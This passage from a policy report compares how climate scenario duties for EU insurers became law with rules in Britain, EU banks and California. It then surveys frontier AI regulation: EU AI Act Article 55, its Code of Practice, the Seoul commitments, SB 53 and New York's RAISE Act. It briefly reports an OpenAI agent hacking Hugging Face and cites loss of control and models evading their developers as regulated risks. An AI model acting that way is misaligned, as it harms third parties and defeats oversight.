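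AMICE also doubted that anyone could learn much from looking decades ahead. Insurers' strategies rarely extend beyond ten years, and it considered any longer quantitative outlook pure speculation. It cited an exploratory exercise in France and had concluded from it that the simplifications needed for a multi-decade analysis made the results useless.

EIOPA replies that a scenario is not a forecast. An insurer deciding whether to expand along a coast needs to know whether the business could become unprofitable, not what its flood claims will be in 2055 to the nearest million. AMICE agreed that long-term climate risks belong in the ORSA and that insurers could assess them qualitatively. It also suggested that supervisors encourage large insurers to make a first assessment of this kind. It objected mainly to long-term figures, which Article 45a does not expressly require.

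AMICE's warning about compliance is harder to answer. It feared that prescriptive exercises would give insurers "a false feeling of control" and distract them from other important risks. A legal duty can make this worse, because an insurer that must produce two scenarios may care more about having them than about learning from them. GDV later observed that one edition of the central banks' climate scenarios contained very small economic shocks. An insurer could use such scenarios, find almost no effect on its investments and believe it had tested itself thoroughly. Supervisors can challenge a weak analysis, but only if they have the expertise and time to read it closely.

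Insurance Europe also defended insurers' discretion in January 2021, and wanted scenarios only where an insurer faced material climate risks. By December 2022, it supported the scenario article. It still thought existing law covered sustainability risks, but saw a benefit in "adding some further details", provided that lawmakers avoided too much prescription and exempted low-risk insurers.

The Commission's proposal already met most of these conditions. The industry gave up its discretion over whether to run scenarios but kept most of its discretion over how to run them. Law360's undated news item *Insurers Warn Against Climate Demands In Capital Rules* suggests the same emphasis, as the industry objected to *prescriptive* scenarios and argued that the rules already dealt with sustainability risks.

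In Parliament, too, few people openly opposed a climate provision. In April 2022, Markus Ferber told the committee that he wanted the directive to take more account of climate risk, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to protect consumers and give more weight to climate risk*. His draft report that June removed climate risk from the text.

### Does guidance alone change behaviour?

EIOPA's main evidence that the general duty was not enough was that only a minority of insurers used climate scenarios in the ORSA five years after Solvency II began to apply. AMICE replied that EIOPA had not said when insurers carried out those assessments, or whether they had had time to change their processes. This is a fair criticism of the figure, but it does not explain why so few insurers had started when the duty to consider long-term risks dated from 2016.

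Evidence that the general duty failed does not show that a specific opinion would fail too. GDV says that insurers have analysed climate scenarios since 2022, well before Article 45a applies, and argues from this that they do not need plans. If insurers did this because of the opinion, their early start also weakens the case for the scenario article, which GDV accepts. However, by 2022 insurers also knew that a law was probably coming, and may have acted for that reason.

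### Does the detail belong in binding rules?

People who agree on a legal duty can still disagree about how much of the method the law should fix. BETTER FINANCE wanted common scenarios so that results could be compared, and EIOPA found in 2025 that insurers' climate assessments were still hard to compare. AMICE thought common scenarios belonged in industry-wide stress tests, which supervisors design to compare companies, and that the ORSA should reflect each company's own view of its risks.

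The draft standard for the risk plans shows how binding detail can go wrong. It would have required insurers to sort risks into the categories of the standard formula. GDV objected that some insurers use an approved internal model with different categories, and that they are expected under Solvency II to use that model to run their business. These insurers would have had to describe the same risks in two ways. EIOPA could have corrected this after the consultation, but once a technical standard is law, an insurer cannot depart from it just because its own method is better.

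The draft also defined "long-term" as at least 15 years. GDV opposed any general requirement to look further ahead than that, arguing that nobody knows what an insurer will own or insure in 2050. The campaign group ShareAction welcomed the draft but wanted insurers to have to look further ahead, urging EIOPA to take "a truly long-term view". The directive leaves the length open.

The Actuarial Association of Europe took a middle position. Its summary, *Consultation on the RTS for the management of sustainability risks* (2025), describes broad support for a principles-based standard, with the plan kept inside existing processes such as the ORSA. The association warned against compulsory metrics that have little relevance to some insurers or need a lot of data. It also asked for practical examples of how to assess social and governance risks, and for guidance to smaller insurers, which might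 otherwise prepare badly for the transition. This preference for explanation over fixed methods supports putting much of the detail in guidance.

The Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial companies, was more critical. It asked for "substantial changes" to the draft, with less reporting, no duplication and closer alignment with other EU directives (IIF, 2025). In its published summary, it does not ask for the plans to be dropped, so its position is between those of the actuaries and GDV.

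Insurers may also object to detail in guidance. GDV insisted that EIOPA must not treat its 2022 application guidance as an implicit part of the binding standard. Insurers who expect worked examples to become requirements later have a reason to oppose even helpful guidance.

### Does a plan add anything to an assessment?

A plan commits the company to a response to what an assessment shows might happen. Solvency II already connects the two, because an insurer must take its ORSA into account in strategic decisions. But Estuary's board could consider a rise in flood claims equal to 3.4% of premiums, decide to wait, and still comply. If it had adopted a target of 2% by 2040, it would have to publish that target, and its supervisor could ask about progress.

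Insurance Europe suggested several targets in 2024, before it asked for deletion. An insurer could set the largest loss it would accept on "stranded assets", which are investments that lose their value in the move to a low-carbon economy, or limit the share of its portfolio exposed to them. It could also track its annual spending on preventing floods and subsidence. A scenario analysis does not produce any of these targets by itself, so the industry's examples show what a plan can add. GDV could answer that a well-run insurer sets such limits anyway as part of ordinary risk management. If so, the plan matters mainly for insurers that would not otherwise set them, and only if supervisors reject empty targets.

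The plan matters most for small insurers such as Dune, which are exempt from the scenarios. It is the only climate provision in the directive that requires them to set a quantifiable target. In 2024, Insurance Europe asked for small and non-complex insurers to be exempted from the plans, to match their exemption from the scenarios. Under that exemption, Dune could disclose a material exposure without setting a target to reduce it, unless its supervisor intervened under the general governance rules.

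## Whether insurers responded to guidance or to the coming law

Most of the insurers that EIOPA examined in 2024 used climate scenarios in their ORSAs, although Article 45a will not require this until 30 January 2027. In 2019, at most 13% had done so. Insurers may have been responding to EIOPA's 2021 opinion, which was guidance, or to the draft law that the Commission published five months later. EIOPA's figures are consistent with either explanation, so they don't settle whether guidance is enough without binding rules.

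### The baseline from 2019

Before writing the opinion, EIOPA asked national supervisors what insurers' ORSAs contained on climate scenarios. Supervisors from all 30 countries of the European Economic Area (EEA) replied. They had analysed the 2019 ORSAs of 1,682 insurers, about three quarters of those under Solvency II. These insurers had more than 80% of the market, measured by premiums for non-life business and assets for life business.

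No more than 13% of the ORSAs referred to climate scenarios. The true share was probably lower, because many supervisors also counted ORSAs that discussed climate risk without running a scenario. Of the analyses supervisors found, 58% were purely qualitative, 20% purely quantitative and 22% a mixture. If those proportions hold for the whole 13%, about one insurer in twenty had put figures on its climate risk. Most of the analyses supervisors found covered the next one to five years or gave no period, and many were hard to tell apart from an ordinary storm or flood test.

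Insurers might have described their scenarios elsewhere, so 23 supervisors also checked annual reports and similar documents from 820 companies. They found references to climate scenarios in at most 10%.

Despite the low figures, many insurers recognised climate change as a risk in their ORSAs, though in general terms, and some wrote that they were already working on quantitative scenarios or planned to. EIOPA also cited a survey by the Sustainable Insurance Forum, a network of supervisors, in which 72% of insurers expected climate change to affect their business. Some of the later increase would therefore probably have happened without the opinion or the law.

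EIOPA published the 13% figure in October 2020, in its *Consultation Paper on draft Opinion on the supervision*. This baseline predates the final opinion by six months and the Commission's proposal by almost a year, so neither text can have influenced it.

### What EIOPA found in 2024

In 2024 EIOPA carried out the monitoring it had announced in the opinion, and reported the results in July 2025. According to EIOPA's *Public Statement on the Monitoring Exercise* (2025), the sample covered about 85% of the EEA market but only about 26% of insurers, so it must have been mostly large companies. EIOPA did not explain how it chose the insurers or which year's ORSAs it used. It acknowledged that smaller insurers might need further work.

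EIOPA found "a clear and very positive shift". Most insurers in the sample now included climate scenarios in their ORSAs and considered both physical and transition risks. Many used quantitative methods, and a growing number linked the results to specific management actions. EIOPA gave no percentages for these findings. In its news article, EIOPA (2025) was slightly more cautious, writing that most insurers include climate risk *assessments* and are making greater use of scenarios.

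The table compares the two exercises.

| | Baseline | Monitoring exercise |
|---|---|---|
| ORSAs examined | 2019 | Year not given |
| First published | October 2020 | July 2025 |
| Share of insurers covered | About 75% | About 26% |
| Share of the market covered | Over 80% | About 85% |
| Insurers using climate scenarios | At most 13% | "Most" |
| Insurers quantifying the effects | Roughly 5% at most | "Many" |
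| Time horizon | Usually one to five years, or not stated | Many still struggled to go beyond the usual ORSA horizon |

EIOPA acknowledged that insurers still often lacked reliable and detailed data, so some simplified the analysis or relied on qualitative assumptions. Long-term scenarios were particularly difficult because the data had gaps, the models were uncertain and business plans covered much shorter periods. It also noted that in parts of the market, the results still had little influence on strategy or capital planning.

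EIOPA also found that insurers in countries with comparable exposures reached different conclusions about whether climate change was material. Differences in their risks did not seem to explain this fully, and EIOPA suspected that insurers were using different thresholds, methods or levels of ambition. It asked national supervisors to follow up. The directive may not resolve this, since Article 45a sets no materiality threshold either.

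### How large was the increase?

The two samples are too different to show how far practice changed. The 2024 sample contained 26% of insurers. If 13% of all insurers used scenarios in 2019, and all of them were large enough to be in the 2024 sample, they would have made up half of it before EIOPA issued its opinion. The finding that "most" of the 2024 sample used scenarios could then reflect almost no increase.

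This extreme case is very unlikely, because 13% was an upper limit and some of the early users were probably small. The spread of quantitative methods also suggests a real improvement. But the published findings are consistent with either a rise from 15% to 90% among large insurers or a rise from 35% to 55%.

They also do not show that most European insurers use climate scenarios. A bare majority of 26% is about 13% of all insurers, and nobody has published a figure for the other 74%. Many of those companies are probably small enough to qualify for the Article 45a exemption. The exercise is therefore more informative about insurers like Estuary, the larger of the two invented companies, than about those like Dune.

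### Guidance and the coming law overlapped

Insurers had only five months to respond to the opinion alone before the Commission published its draft of Article 45a in September 2021. A company that finishes its ORSA each November, as Estuary does, already knew about the proposed law when it completed its first ORSA under the opinion. By the time EIOPA conducted its exercise in 2024, negotiators had agreed on the directive's text.

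The opinion itself gave insurers reason to expect legislation even before September 2021. In it, EIOPA noted that the Commission had published draft binding rules on sustainability risks and was reviewing Solvency II. EIOPA also said it might develop its own expectations further as regulation changed.

In its 2025 statement, EIOPA recalled that its opinion had asked for a scenario in which warming "significantly" exceeds 2°C. That word comes from the directive, not the opinion, which further blurs the distinction between the guidance and the coming law.

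Other changes in the same years pushed insurers in the same direction:

- **A general legal duty.** The delegated regulation on sustainability risks has applied since August 2022, so by 2024 insurers already had some binding rules on climate risk, though none that required scenarios.
- **Company reporting.** In 2019 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on climate reporting for large listed companies, banks and insurers. They recommended describing how the business would fare in one scenario of 2°C or less and another above 2°C. EIOPA based its own two scenarios on these guidelines, so a large insurer could use much of the same work for both purposes.
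- **Stress tests.** In *Managing climate risk while balancing calls for regulatory simplification* (2025), EIOPA mentions a natural catastrophe scenario in its 2018 stress test, its later principles for testing climate risks, and a joint exercise with other EU authorities on the "Fit-for-55" climate package. Insurers that prepared data or models for such tests could reuse them in the ORSA.

Better tools probably helped too. Many insurers in the 2024 sample used the central banks' climate scenarios, which were not yet available for the 2019 ORSAs. EIOPA's 2022 worked examples may have reduced the work further.

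The differences between countries are some evidence that supervisors influenced insurers. Every insurer in the EU faced the same proposed Article 45a, but national supervisors could choose how hard to press insurers on the opinion. If supervisors had no influence, insurers with similar exposures would probably behave more alike across borders. This evidence is weak because EIOPA has not published figures on scenario use by country. Insurers in one country may also resemble each other because they hire the same consultants or follow the same trade association.

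Guidance and law may also have made each other more effective, in which case the increase cannot be divided into a part caused by each. In 2022 an insurer could read the opinion as a preview of Article 45a and buy a flood model knowing that it would need one anyway. The opinion might have been easier to ignore if no law had been proposed, and insurers might have waited until 2027 without the opinion.

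### Britain kept to guidance

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has used supervisory statements instead of a specific law on climate scenarios. It issued the first in 2019, two years before EIOPA's opinion. The second, *SS5/25*, replaced it on 3 December 2025 and covers governance, risk management, climate scenario analysis, data and disclosure.

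The law firm Freshfields explains in *What firms need to know about the PRA's updated expectations* that the new statement took effect on publication and applies to all British insurers and banks. The PRA stressed that the statement contains expectations, not rules, but it probably carries more weight with an insurer than an EIOPA opinion does, because the PRA writes directly to the companies it supervises.

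Consultancies describe uneven progress under the 2019 statement. KPMG (2025) expected the new version to require "significant uplift" to firms' approaches. This could mean many firms never fully met the earlier expectations, or the PRA has raised its standards. Mitiga Solutions' *PRA 2025 and beyond* (2025) describes large institutions as well prepared and many small and mid-sized ones as still building basic capabilities. Both companies sell services in this field, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the gaps.

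Some British insurers also prepared for guidance before it was final. The PRA consulted on its new statement in April 2025, and Hymans Robertson's *PRA finalises expectations on managing climate related risks* reports that some of the better-prepared insurers had been working on the changes since then. The statement was not going to become law. European insurers may have reacted the same way to EIOPA's draft opinion, so an early start does not by itself show that an insurer was preparing for legislation.

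British insurers could serve as a comparison group for EU insurers, since they have had guidance since 2019 but no pending counterpart to Article 45a. If a survey found that they used scenarios as widely in 2024 as similar EU insurers, the prospect of Article 45a probably did little to increase scenario use in the EU. The comparison would be imperfect, because British insurers had two more years to prepare and a different supervisor.

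The PRA also applies its expectations in proportion to a firm's exposure. Mitiga Solutions interprets this to mean that a small firm with a concentrated portfolio may face greater expectations than a large, diversified one. Dune, which insures only homes and businesses on one coast, would therefore not be automatically exempt from scenario analysis in Britain.

### EU banks got the law first

EU lawmakers passed the law for banks before the EBA wrote its guidelines on scenarios. A 2024 directive added Article 87a to the banking rules. According to Chambers and Partners' *Guidelines on ESG risk management emphasize integration of ESG risks*, this article requires banks to have strategies, policies, processes and systems for environmental, social and governance risks. It also instructs the EBA to specify the details.

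The EBA's January 2025 guidelines on managing these risks left the choice of scenarios open. The EBA filled that gap in November 2025 with its *Final Report on Guidelines on Environmental Scenario Analysis*. The new guidelines include a "resilience analysis", in which a bank examines how environmental risks could affect its business model over the medium to long term. The guidelines were due to apply from 11 January 2026, but the EBA postponed them to 1 January 2027 to give banks more time, as the law firm Linklaters reports in *EBA publishes final guidelines on environmental scenarios analysis*.

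These guidelines have more legal force than EIOPA's opinion. National supervisors must report whether they comply, and the EBA's founding regulation requires banks to make every effort to comply. Finland's supervisor reminded its banks of that duty when it confirmed its compliance in *EBA Guidelines on environmental scenario analysis* (2026).

Nobody can yet measure how banks behave under the scenario guidelines, which do not apply until January 2027. Some evidence suggests that supervisors can act without them. According to Mitiga Solutions, the European Central Bank in 2025 fined the Spanish bank ABANCA for inadequate oversight of climate risk.

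The banking case cannot show what guidance achieves without law, because the legal duty came first. But if banks' scenario analyses improve markedly in 2027, after years under a general duty, this would suggest that detailed guidelines add something to an existing legal duty.

### California adopted a regulation

California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, chose a binding regulation. His department published a draft in October 2025, held a hearing on a revised text in July 2026, and had finalised the regulation by early November. Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reports that insurers must examine how climate change, AI, cyberattacks and other long-term threats could affect their finances in the decades ahead, and tell the department how they are preparing. The rule treats AI as a risk to an insurer's own business and places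 no duties on AI developers.

The October 2025 draft, *Workshop Text of Regulation Long-Term Solvency Planning* (2025), set additional requirements for insurers with more than $50 million of annual premiums in the United States, including a materiality assessment, an analysis of the material risks, and projections for 2030, 2040 and 2050. The draft was more precise than Article 45a about dates, but it specified no temperatures. It called for the results of climate stress tests but required some of the supporting material only if it was "in the insurer's possession", so an insurer that had never assessed its resilience could argue that it had little to submit.

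In *'Resilience is a global responsibility'* (2026), the California Department of Insurance describes the regulation as the first of its kind in any US state and says it builds on the experience of regulators in France, Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and Singapore. The department also used guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. A regulator that legislates later can borrow methods that others tested through guidance and pilot exercises, which may partly explain California's speed.

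Public Citizen and other organisations support long-term planning but consider the proposal too weak. Their joint letter, *Response to REG-2025-00025 Documenting Long-term Solvency Planning and Capital Needs Analyses* (2026), asks the department to limit insurers' discretion over materiality. EIOPA's finding that comparable exposures led to different conclusions in different countries supports this concern.

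The regulation is too new for there to be evidence on insurers' practice, and it may change. Lara is term-limited, and his successor, Jane Kim, plans to review his insurance reforms, as Jergler (2026) reports in *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*.

The table sets the four approaches side by side.

| | Order of instruments | Force of the scenario provisions | Evidence on firms' practice |
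|---|---|---|---|
| EU insurers | Opinion 2021, guidance 2022, directive applies 2027 | Not binding until 30 January 2027 | Most of a sample of mainly large insurers used scenarios in 2024 |
| British insurers and banks | Supervisory statements in 2019 and 2025 | Expectations, not rules | Uneven, according to consultancies |
| EU banks | Directive 2024, scenario guidelines apply 2027 | General duty in law, with guidelines that banks must make every effort to follow | None yet under the scenario guidelines |
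| Californian insurers | Regulation final in autumn 2026 | Binding | None yet |

The other three cases don't settle whether European insurers responded to guidance or to the coming law. Each differs from the EU insurance case in several ways, including the supervisor's powers and the type of company, and none has published figures comparable to EIOPA's.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

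EIOPA's opinion covers both Dune and Estuary, but since September 2021 small insurers like Dune have been able to expect an exemption from the future law's scenario requirement. If insurers adopted scenarios mainly because they anticipated the law, those above the size limit should have done so much faster than those below it. If they were mainly responding to the opinion, the two groups should have moved at about the same pace.

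Suppose supervisors found the following shares of insurers using long-term scenarios. The figures are invented.

| | 2019 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the size limit | 15% | 75% | 60 points |
| Below the size limit | 5% | 45% | 40 points |

The smaller insurers' increase of 40 points would reflect the opinion and everything else that affected both groups. The additional 20 points among the larger insurers would be a rough estimate of the coming law's effect. But larger insurers also have more staff and face more reporting rules, so the fairest comparison would be between companies just above and just below the limit, such as non-life insurers with premiums of €110 million and €90 million. Even these companies could not be sure which side of the limit they would fall on while lawmakers were still negotiating the criteria.

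EIOPA's 2024 sample included few of the smaller companies needed for this comparison. But national supervisors already receive every insurer's ORSA report, so they could check past reports and record the first year each insurer used two long-term scenarios.

A sharp rise in 2021 and 2022, when Clarke and Lehane expected insurers to come under pressure, would suggest that insurers responded to guidance, especially if it occurred in countries such as Luxembourg, where the supervisor quickly asked for stress tests. If most of the rise came after December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the directive, that would suggest insurers were responding to the coming law.

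The duty should begin everywhere on 30 January 2027, but member states often write directives into national law late. Supervisors could also compare insurers' use of scenarios before and after that date in countries that transpose the directive on time and those that are late. If use rose sharply only where the national law was in force, binding force would clearly matter. If it did not rise sharply anywhere, the legal duty itself would have added little, although insurers might have acted earlier because they expected it.

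For this comparison, supervisors should count the insurers that have specified two scenarios, not those that have completed analyses of their effects. Article 45a lets insurers wait up to three years between these analyses, so counting them in 2027 could make the law look ineffective even if insurers were only using the time it allows. Supervisors should also judge the quality of the work, because an insurer can meet the new legal duty with two scenarios that its board never discusses.

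The sustainability risk plans could show how insurers respond when a legal duty is being removed rather than introduced. The Commission may propose deleting the duty to prepare these plans before most insurers have much experience with it. If insurers then abandoned their plans, they had probably been preparing them mainly because the law required it. If many kept setting and publishing targets, the more likely reason would be supervisors' expectations or the insurers' own interests.

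## How duties to assess frontier AI risk have entered the law so far

Insurers had guidance on climate scenario analysis years before the law that requires it. Duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have developed in a different order in the EU than in the United States. The EU passed a statute in 2024, and a voluntary code supplied the detail a year later. In the United States, companies wrote their own safety policies first, and California made much of that practice compulsory in 2025.

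### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is a regulation, so it binds companies directly without member states having to transpose it. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, two days after EIOPA published its climate opinion. The proposal dealt with AI systems for particular purposes, such as recruitment, and had no separate duties for the general-purpose models behind them. Lawmakers added duties for those models during the negotiations, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

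Article 55 applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning companies that develop such models and place them on the EU market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines systemic risks as those that arise specifically from the abilities of the most capable models. These risks can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on a model, and they include serious harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

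The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current text of the article. Providers must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
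- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack

The second duty goes further than Article 45a of Solvency II, because providers have to reduce the risks as well as assess them. But Article 55 is less specific about how to assess them. It does not name particular risks, prescribe scenarios or set an interval between assessments. It does not require providers to publish the results either, although the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

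The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A model that a company uses only internally may therefore fall outside Article 55, even though the article covers risks from development once it applies to a model.

### A computing threshold instead of a materiality assessment

An AI provider has less discretion than an insurer does when assessing materiality, because Article 51 presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications).

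A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would need about 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold.

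The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate an equally capable model below the threshold, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

Article 55 has no exemption for small companies. A start-up that trained such a model and offered it in the EU would have the same basic duties as Google, wherever the start-up was based. Releasing the model under an open-source licence would not remove those duties.

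The Commission has published guidelines on which models the rules cover. It says in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not legally binding but that it will base its enforcement on them. EIOPA's opinion has a similar function for insurers, except that EIOPA does not supervise insurers itself.

### The Code of Practice supplies the detail

Article 55 does not specify which dangers a company must test for or how much testing is enough. The Act left this to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from around a thousand participants. The Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duty began.

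The Code's chapter on safety and security is the one that covers Article 55. A company that signs it writes a framework explaining how it will assess and control systemic risks. It must consider at least four kinds of risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over the model

For each risk, the company estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, using tests of the model and other evidence. It compares the result with acceptance criteria it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model. It records its reasoning in a report to the AI Office when it places the model on the market.

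The Code also supplies the missing intervals. Companies review their frameworks at least once a year and generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, compared with every three years under Article 45a. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

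Signing the Code is voluntary. A company can use it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A company that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. This resembles "comply or explain" under EIOPA's guidelines, except that the company must explain, rather than the national supervisor.

The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

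### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation left Article 55 and the computing threshold unchanged but altered the status of the Code.

The original Act let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure, and give it general validity in the EU. Lawmakers removed that power, reasoning in recital 41 that formal approval was not strictly necessary because a code has limited legal effect and creates no presumption that a company complies. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its conclusion. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, but recital 41 indicates that providers can rely on one the Commission has found adequate.

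Article 56(9) also gives the Commission a fallback that it lacks for insurers' sustainability risk plans. The Commission could have written binding common rules if the Code had not been finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office had found it inadequate.

The Omnibus also postponed the separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, partly because the technical standards were late. Many of these duties, due to apply in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The EU did not postpone insurers' sustainability risk plans in the same way.

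### Enforcement in the EU

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, which gave providers a year to adjust. For models that were on the market before the duty began, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for a deliberate or negligent breach, or for failing to supply information properly.

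The Commission can also inspect models and block their access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its capacity to use these powers is less certain. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources but leaves the amount to the budget.

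The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then the Commission also had a specific incident to consider, because in July an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

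On 11 September, after a journalist asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said providers should get their models under control. He added that the Commission could require them to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall over specific incidents. In October, Euronews (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, treated such incidents as the first test of enforcement.

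These are early steps, and a warning at a press briefing has no legal effect by itself. A request for information matters more, because the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if it never proves that the provider failed to assess risk.

### Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments

In September 2023, three months before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company would need at each one. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

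Under each of these policies, the company identifies a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for signs of it. If the tests suggest that a model has the ability or is close to having it, the company applies stronger security or limits access. Like a climate scenario, this method connects an assumed danger to a decision, but an AI developer can test an actual model, while an insurer has to estimate conditions decades ahead.

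Governments then asked more companies to do the same. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day the Council gave the AI Act its final approval, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Chinese and Emirati ones. Each promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training
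- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds
- publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025

The third promise was the most demanding, but each company set its own thresholds and nobody could enforce them. The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had published policies by March 2025. A company could also change its policy. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

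In October 2023 President Biden required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10²⁶ threshold remains in state law.

The European and American sequences also overlap. Under the Code of Practice, companies are to write a framework that sets risk levels and safeguards in advance, much like the frameworks companies had already promised in Seoul. The EU legislated before it had its own guidance, but its experts could draw on nearly two years of company practice when they wrote the detail.

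### California's SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025, he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, the first state law of its kind. Its effective date is 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

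SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A small company with a very powerful model therefore has lighter duties in California than in the EU.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Neither Article 45a nor Article 55 contains such numerical thresholds.

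A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards and decides whether to release a model. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessment and the role of any outside evaluators.

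SB 53 explicitly covers models that a developer uses only inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from this internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

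The most important provision may be the duty to follow the published framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked only its reputation. Now California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But companies still write their own frameworks, and it is hard to prove that a company violated a vague commitment, so the law could encourage cautious companies to commit to less.

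California's penalty is also small compared with the EU's. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, one maximum penalty in California would be 0.005% of revenue, while a fine under the AI Act could be up to 3%. Several violations could increase the Californian total.

The public knows little about how the reporting duties work in practice, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk are confidential. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents that does not identify the companies.

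### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York largely followed it. The New York legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

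Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York lawmakers replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with language from California's law. The original bill covered models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, but the final version uses California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for severe risks, review it every year and report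 on new models.

New York kept some stricter rules. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The larger difference may be that New York gives broad powers to write rules and enforce the law to its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. In California, developers provide most of the detail. New York's regulator could make expectations more specific without a new statute, which is closer to the EU's system of legislation supplemented by detailed binding rules.

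### Federal attempts to override state law

By the end of November 2026, the federal government had been trying for a year to limit state AI laws but had not passed a statute limiting them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the attempts.

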